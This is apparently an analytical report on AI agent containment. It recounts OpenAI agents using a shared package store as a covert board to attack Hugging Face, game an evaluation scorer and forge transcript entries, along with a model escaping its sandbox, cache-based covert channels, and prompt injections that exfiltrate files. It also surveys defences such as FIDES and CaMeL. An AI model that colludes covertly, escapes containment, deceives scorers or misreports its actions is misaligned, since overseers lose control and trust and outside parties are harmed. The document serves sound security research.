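Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to one agent, whose task was to exploit a particular flaw in a program. The agent worked out that the flaw could not produce the required result. It had already noticed traces of other agents' downloads in the store, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In its chain of thought, one agent described the store as "a covert mailbox among agents".

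Other agents had started a smaller board elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier, and the agent behind the main board did not know about it. So at least two agents came up with the idea separately within a day. However, OpenAI had trained their model while the earlier board was in use. Training changes a model's parameters, so the model may have learned to look for this kind of channel, and deleting the old messages could not undo that.

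The store also passed on information that was not addressed to anyone. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's sandboxes broke Lampson's rule against keeping anything between calls because they shared a store that kept what earlier agents had written.

### What the agents did together

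Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 95% of the participants ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual cybersecurity filters.

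All the agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a given flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the strings without exploiting anything. They had also read the paper describing the evaluation and concluded that an automated scorer would check their methods, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

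Agents used the board to run experiments that none of them could have done alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer responds. Some agents set up programs that would send information to the board after the agents themselves had finished. Others tried things that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the rest. One agent coordinated much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

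The messages also affected what agents were willing to do. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but noted in its chain of thought that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that "GO authorization" had arrived and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give that authorization.

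Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Agents have also communicated outside the company's own store. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted on a German wiki over six weeks, using 3,700 names. They shared test answers and discussed ways out of the sandbox. A public wiki is riskier than an internal store because outsiders can also write on it. If agents accept instructions from strangers who appear to be agents, a person could direct them by posing as one.

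OpenAI has also reported incidents during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular. These are weaker evidence about isolation because the agents didn't have to get past a working barrier to reach the internet. The institute had given them access on purpose, and Irregular had left it open through a configuration error.

### How METR investigated

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and chain of thought. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

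At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had interacted with the main board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

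Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident, do most of the reading. It made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the researchers did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this.

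The transcripts were not completely reliable. Some agents had found a way to make one command appear in the record while a different one ran, and at least 96 transcripts contained such false entries. The entries investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful deception would have been harder to spot.

The total number of messages is probably the most reliable result, because it comes directly from the store. The number of agents in the attack depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified their activity, and the account of their motives depends on its summaries and on short extracts that the investigators checked.

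METR's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from after 7 July. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. The evidence on causes and safeguards therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report mentions every important omission it knows of.

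### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This fits the explanation that agents looked for help when they were stuck. Many of the unsolved tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If that estimate is right, the models must have passed some of the remaining tasks in unintended ways.

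Agents that used more reasoning effort were also more likely to take part. OpenAI had allowed some of them to work far longer than its products permit, to measure the limits of what the models could do. More time gives an agent more chances both to try risky methods and to find an existing board, and the figures don't separate these effects.

OpenAI then reviewed one of the training runs that had produced the research model. As training continued, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Some agents had first written notes in shared systems as reminders to themselves, and other agents discovered from these notes that they were not alone.

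OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the training rewarded it for this. OpenAI suspects that agents carried over a habit of leaving notes from its collaboration tool. This is plausible, but a stronger test would be to train the same model without the tool and see whether it still left notes.

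### How much OpenAI's usual safeguards helped

The agents in July ran without many of the safeguards on OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the same model ran with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. The instructions for Codex, for instance, encourage the model to stay within bounds.

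However, the test measured break-ins, and the first message board did not require one. A 100-fold reduction may also leave a problem when there are many agents. If the safeguards cut the share of agents that would break into something from one in 50 to one in 5,000, four out of 20,000 agents would still do so, down from 400. In July, a single agent started the main board, and hundreds of others joined after finding it.

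OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested it on.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to get better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and because the agents tended to write openly about what they were doing, even when trying to deceive the scorer. A monitor would be less likely to catch a model that left its intentions out of its chain of thought.

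In June, the responders had identified the message board but let the run continue. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment at OpenAI. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up websites' network addresses. *Agent是关不住的* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot.

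A chatbot is useful to an isolated agent because it can answer questions, and some chatbots can also search the web. But every question the agent asks sends information out of the sandbox, just as a search query does.

OpenAI's staff stopped the model by hand about two and a half hours after confirming the alert. According to TechSpot's headline, the kill switch had failed. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the response took about five times as long as allowed, not counting the time spent confirming the alert.

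The company suspended all training, evaluation and other work in which its strongest models used tools. It resumed this work on 1 October with new containment, including offline environments.

This single event is much less informative than July about how often agents behave this way, but it shows that the problem did not end when OpenAI shut down the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Messages through shared hardware

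OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes October tests in which the company had its strongest models attack its own containment to find weaknesses. The models found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.

In one test, two agents worked in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers, with no network connection between them and no file that both could write to. They still shared a physical processor, which keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. One agent changed what was in the cache, and the other detected the change from how long its own reads took.

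In another test, one agent made a shared storage device alternately busy and idle, and the other measured how quickly the device responded. Lampson described a nearly identical disk channel in 1973. A third channel used a shared store of the certificates that websites present to prove their identity.

The agents had a lot of help. Huxiu reports that OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and information about vulnerabilities, and that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* notes that security researchers had already used the same method, moving data between virtual machines through a processor's cache. It also says the agents got around the isolation "when asked".

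The tests are good evidence that current agents can use these channels under favourable conditions, but almost no evidence about whether an agent would do so unprompted. In July the agents had a much easier route through the package store and no reason to use the processor. Their persistence makes it more plausible that some would look for a harder route if the easy ones were closed, at least given as much time.

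Two agents with no prior arrangement would also find it harder to make contact through timing signals. A note in a package store stays there until another agent reads it, but a timing signal is lost unless the receiver is on the same machine and measuring at the right moment. The agents also need a common code, and copies of the same model may have an advantage in this. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents in July understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because the sender and receiver were so alike.

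Most of the channels in the October tests were slow, so they would be of little use for moving large files like the 16-megabyte archive that agents copied out of Hugging Face in July. But the agents got into Hugging Face with login credentials that one of them had found and posted on the board, and even a slow channel could send those.

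## Can information-flow control govern what passes through a model's context?

While a filter looks for secrets in what an agent sends, information-flow control tracks what the agent has read. It attaches a label to each piece of data, gives the same label to anything computed from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. It therefore doesn't need to recognise an encoding. In the earlier example, the square of 7,316 would have the same label as 7,316.

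### Labels and how they combine

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label data for both secrecy and trust. In the simplest version, each piece of data is labeled secret or public, and trusted or untrusted. Anything computed from several pieces of data takes the strictest label of each kind, so a summary of a secret file and an untrusted web page is both secret and untrusted.

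Labels can also name people. A secrecy label then lists who may read the data, and the label on combined data keeps only the names that were on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. A trust label lists who might have written the data. When two pieces of data are combined, the new trust label keeps every name from either list, because any of those people could have influenced the result.

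Costa and colleagues at Microsoft describe two basic rules. An agent may do something consequential, such as paying a bill, only if all the information used in the decision is trusted. It may send data only to people allowed to read it. The second rule alone would not stop planted instructions from taking over an agent, but it would stop the agent from sending a secret file to the outsider who planted them.

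### One label for the whole context

Labels are fairly easy to track in an ordinary program. If the program adds a tax to a price, the total depends on those two numbers and not on a customer's address stored elsewhere. But a language model processes its whole context together, and there is no precise way to tell which parts affected a given word. So once secret and public data share a context, any output may depend on either.

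The conservative answer is to give every output the strictest label in the context. If the context holds *n* messages with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, and ⊔ means combining labels as above, then

ℓ(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

The harness adds each tool result to the context, so the label can become stricter as the agent works but never looser.

This soon interferes with ordinary tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a free evening, choose a concert from a venue's website and add it to the calendar. The calendar is secret and trusted, while the website is public and untrusted.

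| What the agent has read | Label of the context | Can it open a web page? | Can it change the calendar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | Public, trusted | Yes | Yes |
| The calendar | Secret, trusted | No | Yes |
| The website | Public, untrusted | Yes | No |
| Both | Secret, untrusted | No | No |

If the agent reads the calendar first, it can't then open the website, because the request might reveal something about the user's plans. If it opens the website first, it can still read the calendar, but it can't add the concert, because the website might have contained planted instructions. The task fails in either order, even if the website contains no planted instructions. At best, the agent can recommend a concert and leave the user to add it to the calendar.

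A developer could loosen the rule by estimating which messages influenced an answer and having the model answer again with only those messages in its context. Costa and colleagues' framework allows this, but they took a different approach.

### Keeping data out of the context

When a tool returns something that would make the context's label stricter, the FIDES system stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. To send three emails to a colleague, for example, the model needs only the name of the variable that contains them. The context stays trusted, and FIDES can still check the emails' own labels before sending them.

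Other tasks require a model to read the hidden data. FIDES can give these tasks to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model's answer goes into another variable, and if the main model opens that variable, its context takes on the stricter label. The developer can make an exception for answers with only a few possible values.

Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the main model may read this one-bit answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A malicious email could still cause a wrong answer or a false date, but it couldn't give the main model new instructions.

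Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments. It also includes attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without attacks. The last row is an unweighted average.

| Environment | No rules | Rules, one label for the context | Rules, FIDES |
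|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The rules stopped every attack, with or without FIDES. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. AgentDojo's scoring recorded a few successes even with the rules, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and judged that none was a real breach. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the agent with one label for its whole context. With o1, a model better at reasoning, the lead grew to 16 points. Travel tasks were an exception with GPT-4o, because the rules allowed many of the travel tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o sometimes used variables incorrectly.

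Both protected agents performed far worse than the unprotected one. Some of the failures were by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule on trust forbids.

The perfect security score also depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a developer has no list of future attacks. In these tests, FIDES hid data only because they were untrusted, not because they were secret, so the results are much better evidence about planted instructions than about how well an agent can work with confidential files.

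### An answer with eight possible values

Suppose a quarantined model reads messages from customers and may return only one of eight categories, such as "complaint" or "refund". As with the eight meeting dates, each answer carries at most three bits. An outsider who plants instructions in a message can change only which category the main model sees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses the same reasoning to let an agent treat a category taken from an untrusted email as trusted.

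The total still grows with each answer, so a quarantined model that can read a 256-bit encryption key could pass on the whole key in 86 answers. A six-digit login code has one million possible values and needs only seven answers, which can distinguish more than two million. A rule that checks only whether each answer is one of the eight categories would allow every one of these answers.

Such a leak would require the quarantined model to encode the key in its answers, because of planted instructions or for some other reason. The answers would also have to affect something an outsider can observe. An outsider learns nothing if the agent uses the categories to sort messages into private folders. But if the agent uses them to choose which of eight standard replies to send each customer, someone who sees 86 of the replies could recover the key.

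The simplest protection is to give the quarantined model only the message it must classify, so that the key never enters its context. A developer can also limit the number of calls per job, or keep a running account of what information has left, as Metere's monitor does. FIDES records whether an answer is a yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text, but Costa and colleagues left the two restricted types out of their AgentDojo tests.

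*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies a similar restriction to a checker. Ordinary code tracks which records the agent has read, and the checker, a separate language model, compares those records with the agent's proposed message. This lets it catch a paraphrase that a filter would miss. The checker replies only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation might reveal what is in the records. Each reply can still carry one bit, and the checker can make mistakes.

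### Making the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes what the agent may do before the agent reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's parts work together. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts information when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the developer's policies.

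For example, a user might ask the agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him that a meeting is at three. The program reads the chat, extracts the address and sends the message. Someone in the chat could trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, but could not add another step to the program. A policy can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

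In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call CaMeL's guarantee *control-flow integrity*, which means that every tool call must follow a plan that depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of any branches in the plan the agent takes, but can't create a new one. CaMeL has no general proof that its interpreter tracks every flow of information, and Garby and colleagues report that its developers called formalising it a "crucial direction" for future work.

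This protection can be expensive. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each:

| | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs completed, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Ordinary runs completed, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, both models | 5 of 622 | 0 of 588 |

The attack figures include only runs that finished. Fixing the plan in advance seems to have prevented most attacks, because few succeeded even without policies. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of the policies, which matter most when the attacker can misuse a step already in the plan.

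*SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar trade-off on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The comparison comes from a competitor, and adapting CaMeL may have made it fail some tasks, but the low completion rate fits Garby and colleagues' results. CaMeL can also ask the user to approve a blocked action. This would let it complete more tasks, but people who have to approve many requests may stop reading them.

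Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL partly because they have to plan before seeing tool results, and better models may reduce this loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned CaMeL's policies off and tested five models on a benchmark about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent needed an extra step that became apparent only from a tool's result. A better model can anticipate more of these steps, but it still can't complete a task that requires a flow of information the policies forbid.

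### Checking plans and connecting agents

Because the plan exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, software can also check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a map of every path the program could take, then tests each path against the developer's rules. One rule might forbid messages to a recipient whose address came from untrusted data. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can revise the plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. While the program runs, CaMeL still has to check anything that depends on actual values.

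*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The privileged model writes a plan with branches and loops, and a quarantined vision model answers questions in the plan about what is on the screen. An altered picture could no longer make the agent run an arbitrary command, but it could still cause a false answer that makes the agent take the wrong branch.

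Labels can disappear when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The first agent retrieved the applicants' details from a database that contained planted instructions. A coordinating agent put the summary into a request to the third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted because it came from its user, the coordinator. As a result, it also emailed the details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own plan.

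The researchers' solution was to send the trusted instructions and the untrusted data separately, with the labels attached to the data. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent. No attacks succeeded with the new method. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

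### When an action reveals the data behind it

Suppose the rules let the agent with the concert task learn whether the user is free on Friday, because the answer is only one bit. Depending on the answer, the agent then opens the page for Friday's concert or Saturday's. Its request contains nothing copied from the calendar, but the venue can guess which evening is free. This is an *implicit flow*, in which an action reveals the data that led to it. In an *explicit flow*, the agent copies or transforms the data itself, for example by putting a calendar entry in a search query.

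Costa and colleagues prove that their method can prevent explicit flows of secrets. Let *g* be the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the stored data that look identical to an outsider. The guarantee is that they still look identical after those calls:

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

The formula uses the same *g* on both sides. If the agent makes one sequence of calls when Friday is free and another when it isn't, the sequence reveals whether Friday is free without breaking the guarantee. Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive, because after using a tool with access to secrets, an agent could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects. Their guarantee also doesn't cover timing or network packet size, and the proof assumes that the model always gives the same output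 for the same input.

In tests for *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES detected 17 of 40 implicit flows and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where the data had not spread. The study's own tracker, NeuroTaint, detected 37 of the flows and raised one false alarm. The misses are unsurprising, since FIDES does not claim to control implicit flows. The false alarms result from assuming that everything in a context affects everything in the output.

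*PolicySniff* (2026) reports that CaMeL's developers considered programs that contact an outside site only if a secret condition holds, or that reveal something by stopping with an error. CaMeL's strict mode covers their examples by labelling actions according to the conditions that led to them. The developers also considered a program that measures time, and gave the interpreter no clock.

Garby and colleagues found two remaining leaks. In the first, CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter when the program changes the variable, but not when a secret condition causes the program to leave it unchanged. Similarly, if a neighbour has promised to close her blinds when she gets bad news, you learn something from seeing them open, even though she did nothing.

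The second leak is in the code around the interpreter, which retries after a program fails. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal one bit about the secret data, and repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes on, but without a formal guarantee.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that Python's flexible types and error handling make strong guarantees difficult, and recommended a language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built one, LLMbda, which labels every value and tracks the conditions behind each action. They proved a form of noninterference for every LLMbda program, including those a model writes while the agent is running, and checked the proof by computer. Their definition of noninterference compares the probabilities of different outputs, so it allows for the randomness of language models.

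A program may deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted, but Garby and colleagues proved that doing so cannot release secrets. The proof doesn't cover information that leaks through response times or through whether a program finishes.

The LLMbda agent completed 36 of 48 ordinary banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. This comparison somewhat overstates LLMbda's advantage, because its agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies and could choose to trust certain data. Across three models, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The attack failed when the researchers removed the agent's ability to trust such data. However, the two models they retested then completed fewer ordinary runs, 30 and 26 instead of 36 and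 31.

### What websites can infer

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, studied implicit flows in ordinary web research. Their agents visited a website that offered several relevant pages. The agents never sent the user's private question, but the researchers tried to infer it from the pages each agent chose. To do this, the website's operator needs a way to bring agents to the site, such as a link on another page, but does not need to monitor their other traffic.

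The researchers tested four agents and three models on 500 questions from Stack Exchange and 378 turns of conversation. They scored their guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of true facts they found, and has a perfect score of 1. Their guesses scored 0.89 on the subjects of the Stack Exchange questions and 0.80 on facts about the users in the conversations. When they replaced one agent's choices with random ones, the scores fell to about 0.1, so most of the information came from what the agent chose to read.

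Liang and colleagues then tried four existing defences. None lowered the scores by more than 0.03, and FIDES lowered the score for Stack Exchange questions only from 0.89 to 0.87. FIDES may have had little effect because it treats the user's messages as public by default, which would leave its rules with no secret to protect. A developer could label the question as secret, but the conservative rule would then stop the agent from searching the web at all.

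The researchers' own defence worked better. It downloads every page that a site links to, whatever the user asked, and lets the agent choose among the local copies. If the agent needs something else, the defence mixes that request with randomly chosen ones. This resembles Lampson's masking, because the traffic reaching the website depends much less on the secret. The score for Stack Exchange questions fell to 0.39, mainly because the researchers could no longer tell which pages the agent had needed.

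Each question then required 4.3 times as many page downloads, but only 1.3 times as much text for the model to process. That overhead may be reasonable for research on a sensitive subject. The method can't hide an action that has consequences. For example, an agent can download the pages for eight concerts to conceal which evening the user is free, but it can hardly book all eight.

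## Do the sandboxes in use account for the model as a conduit?

Developers designed most agent sandboxes to contain code, but the model can still carry information out of them. How well a sandbox handles this depends on what it isolates, which shared services the agent can still reach, whether the model connection and any rendering tools are inside it, and who reads the agent's output. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their systems to answer most of these questions.

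### OpenAI's environment before July 2026

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. It controlled network access separately from the container. Some jobs had no internet access or tools, while others could use the package store or a web cache, both of which were shared services. The web cache fetched internet content under central controls.

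In its incident report, OpenAI lists the risks it had in mind: unauthorised outbound traffic, connections to prohibited sites, and too little information about what a model had done on the network. The list does not mention agents using an approved service to talk to each other, as they later did in the package store.

OpenAI provided the web cache so that agents could get content from the web, but agents could also use it to send information out and change things on the web. In May, agents working through the cache found other people's Hugging Face access tokens online and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face.

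On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package store, which had its own internet connection. The controls worked as designed, but the design let the agent reach a service with more access than it had, so containment depended on that service too.

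### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now puts several layers of isolation around its agents' code, according to APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. A container limits which files and programs the code can access. The container runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles requests for files, memory and devices. Firewalls and access rules around the physical server are supposed to hold even if an agent takes over the server.

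The virtual machine addresses a weakness of containers. The technology news site The Stack explains that containers on one machine share its kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw might gain control of the whole machine. Google's open-source tool gVisor intercepts many of a container's requests before they reach the kernel, but an attacker could break gVisor first and then the kernel. A small virtual machine gives each sandbox its own kernel, and the processor helps enforce the separation.

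All of this makes it harder for code to escape, but for the model as a conduit, it matters more that OpenAI removed most access to the internet. In August it barred high-risk jobs from any direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for jobs that needed it, and allowed live fetching for other research only case by case. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that by October the company's most advanced models were browsing and searching a stored copy of the web during training. A search query still leaves the sandbox, but it goes to a collection that OpenAI controls. An agent can't leak private data by writing it into a web address if no outside server receives the request.

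OpenAI also removed shared services it considered vulnerable and cut back permanent permissions, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It could not remove all of them. Pearl's *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents to Use* (2026) quotes the company as saying that complete disconnection "isn't currently feasible", because it needs outside connections to run and monitor its experiments. APPSO reports that these connections carry performance figures, logs and authentication.

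These services can become confused deputies too. In one of the October tests, OpenAI gave an agent full control of a server from the start to see whether the outer layers could contain it on their own. The agent found a way to reach outside addresses through the performance-metrics service, which OpenAI had kept partly to monitor the agents.

One of the August rules comes close to treating the model's own output as a hazard. OpenAI requires strong isolation for software that runs model-written code and for any software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. That presumably includes programs that score answers and renderers that turn them into pictures. The rule should stop a malicious answer from taking over the program that processes it, but it doesn't limit what an ordinary answer can reveal to that program or to whoever reads the result.

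### Watching the model and stopping it

OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch much of what isolation doesn't prevent. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. The investigators check the agent's tool calls and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. Since August, OpenAI has required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its Astra models, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

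A monitor of this kind can in principle detect a leak that no network control would detect, such as a secret copied into an approved message. It would have more trouble detecting a secret conveyed by the choice between two reasonable messages, unless the agent's reasoning or internal activity revealed it.

Detection also helps only if somebody can act on it. Monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

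Suppose that monitoring again takes 15 minutes and somebody orders the halt at once. The channel then stays open for 935 seconds. The slowest channel that could deliver a 256-bit key in that time runs at

256 / 935 ≈ 0.27 bits per second

which is well below the 1 bit per second that the Orange Book considered acceptable in most settings. A channel running at 100 bits per second would deliver about 12 kilobytes, a tiny part of the 16-megabyte archive in the earlier example. A fast halt is therefore good protection for large files and poor protection for passwords, even when everything works.

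Pearl noticed that OpenAI's October description of the new environment contains canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that mark a document for removal from training data. OpenAI says it included them to keep the description out of the data it uses to train future models. Otherwise, a model could learn the layout of its containment during training, without needing a covert channel. The strings work only if the people who collect the data look for them, and they don't keep out news articles that describe the same design.

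### Anthropic's products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* covers systems that customers use. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container whose files last only for the session. The container mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates customers from one another. It does not restrict connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as a customer's email or code repository. Output from the code and data from the connectors can end up in the same context.

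Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's own computer. At first it asked for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they became less attentive as the requests accumulated. The company then added a sandbox that lets commands read files but write only within the project folder, and that blocks network access by default. This cut requests by 84%. However, a command that can read a file can still print the file's contents into the model's context.

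Claude Cowork is for office workers who can't be expected to judge a command before approving it. Anthropic put it in a full virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen and a settings folder. Passwords stay on the host computer. In the first version, the harness also ran inside the virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the harness out and left only the code inside.

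Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach. That is reasonable for code, but Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. A single context can now include output from both the virtual machine and tools that run outside it, much like the two environments in the example of the number 7,316. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which of these servers to allow.

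OpenAI has given Codex users a way to put an MCP server in the sandbox, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example. OpenAI's earlier documentation left MCP servers to enforce their own limits. Sandboxing a server restricts what its code can do on the computer, but the server still returns its results to the model.

### When the approved address is the model's own

After a leak in Cowork, Anthropic brought the product's connection to the model inside its sandbox boundary, the clearest published case of a vendor doing so. The virtual machine's proxy had allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded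 the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the files through because Anthropic's address was on its list of allowed destinations. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of destinations that were safe to contact, but approving its API for calls to the model also allowed uploads to any customer's account. It now suggests that developers treat each entry as permission to use every function at that address.

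Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, which intercepts traffic to the API and accepts only requests carrying the credential that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch outside material, the kind of route that Prime Intellect's agent found at OpenAI. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

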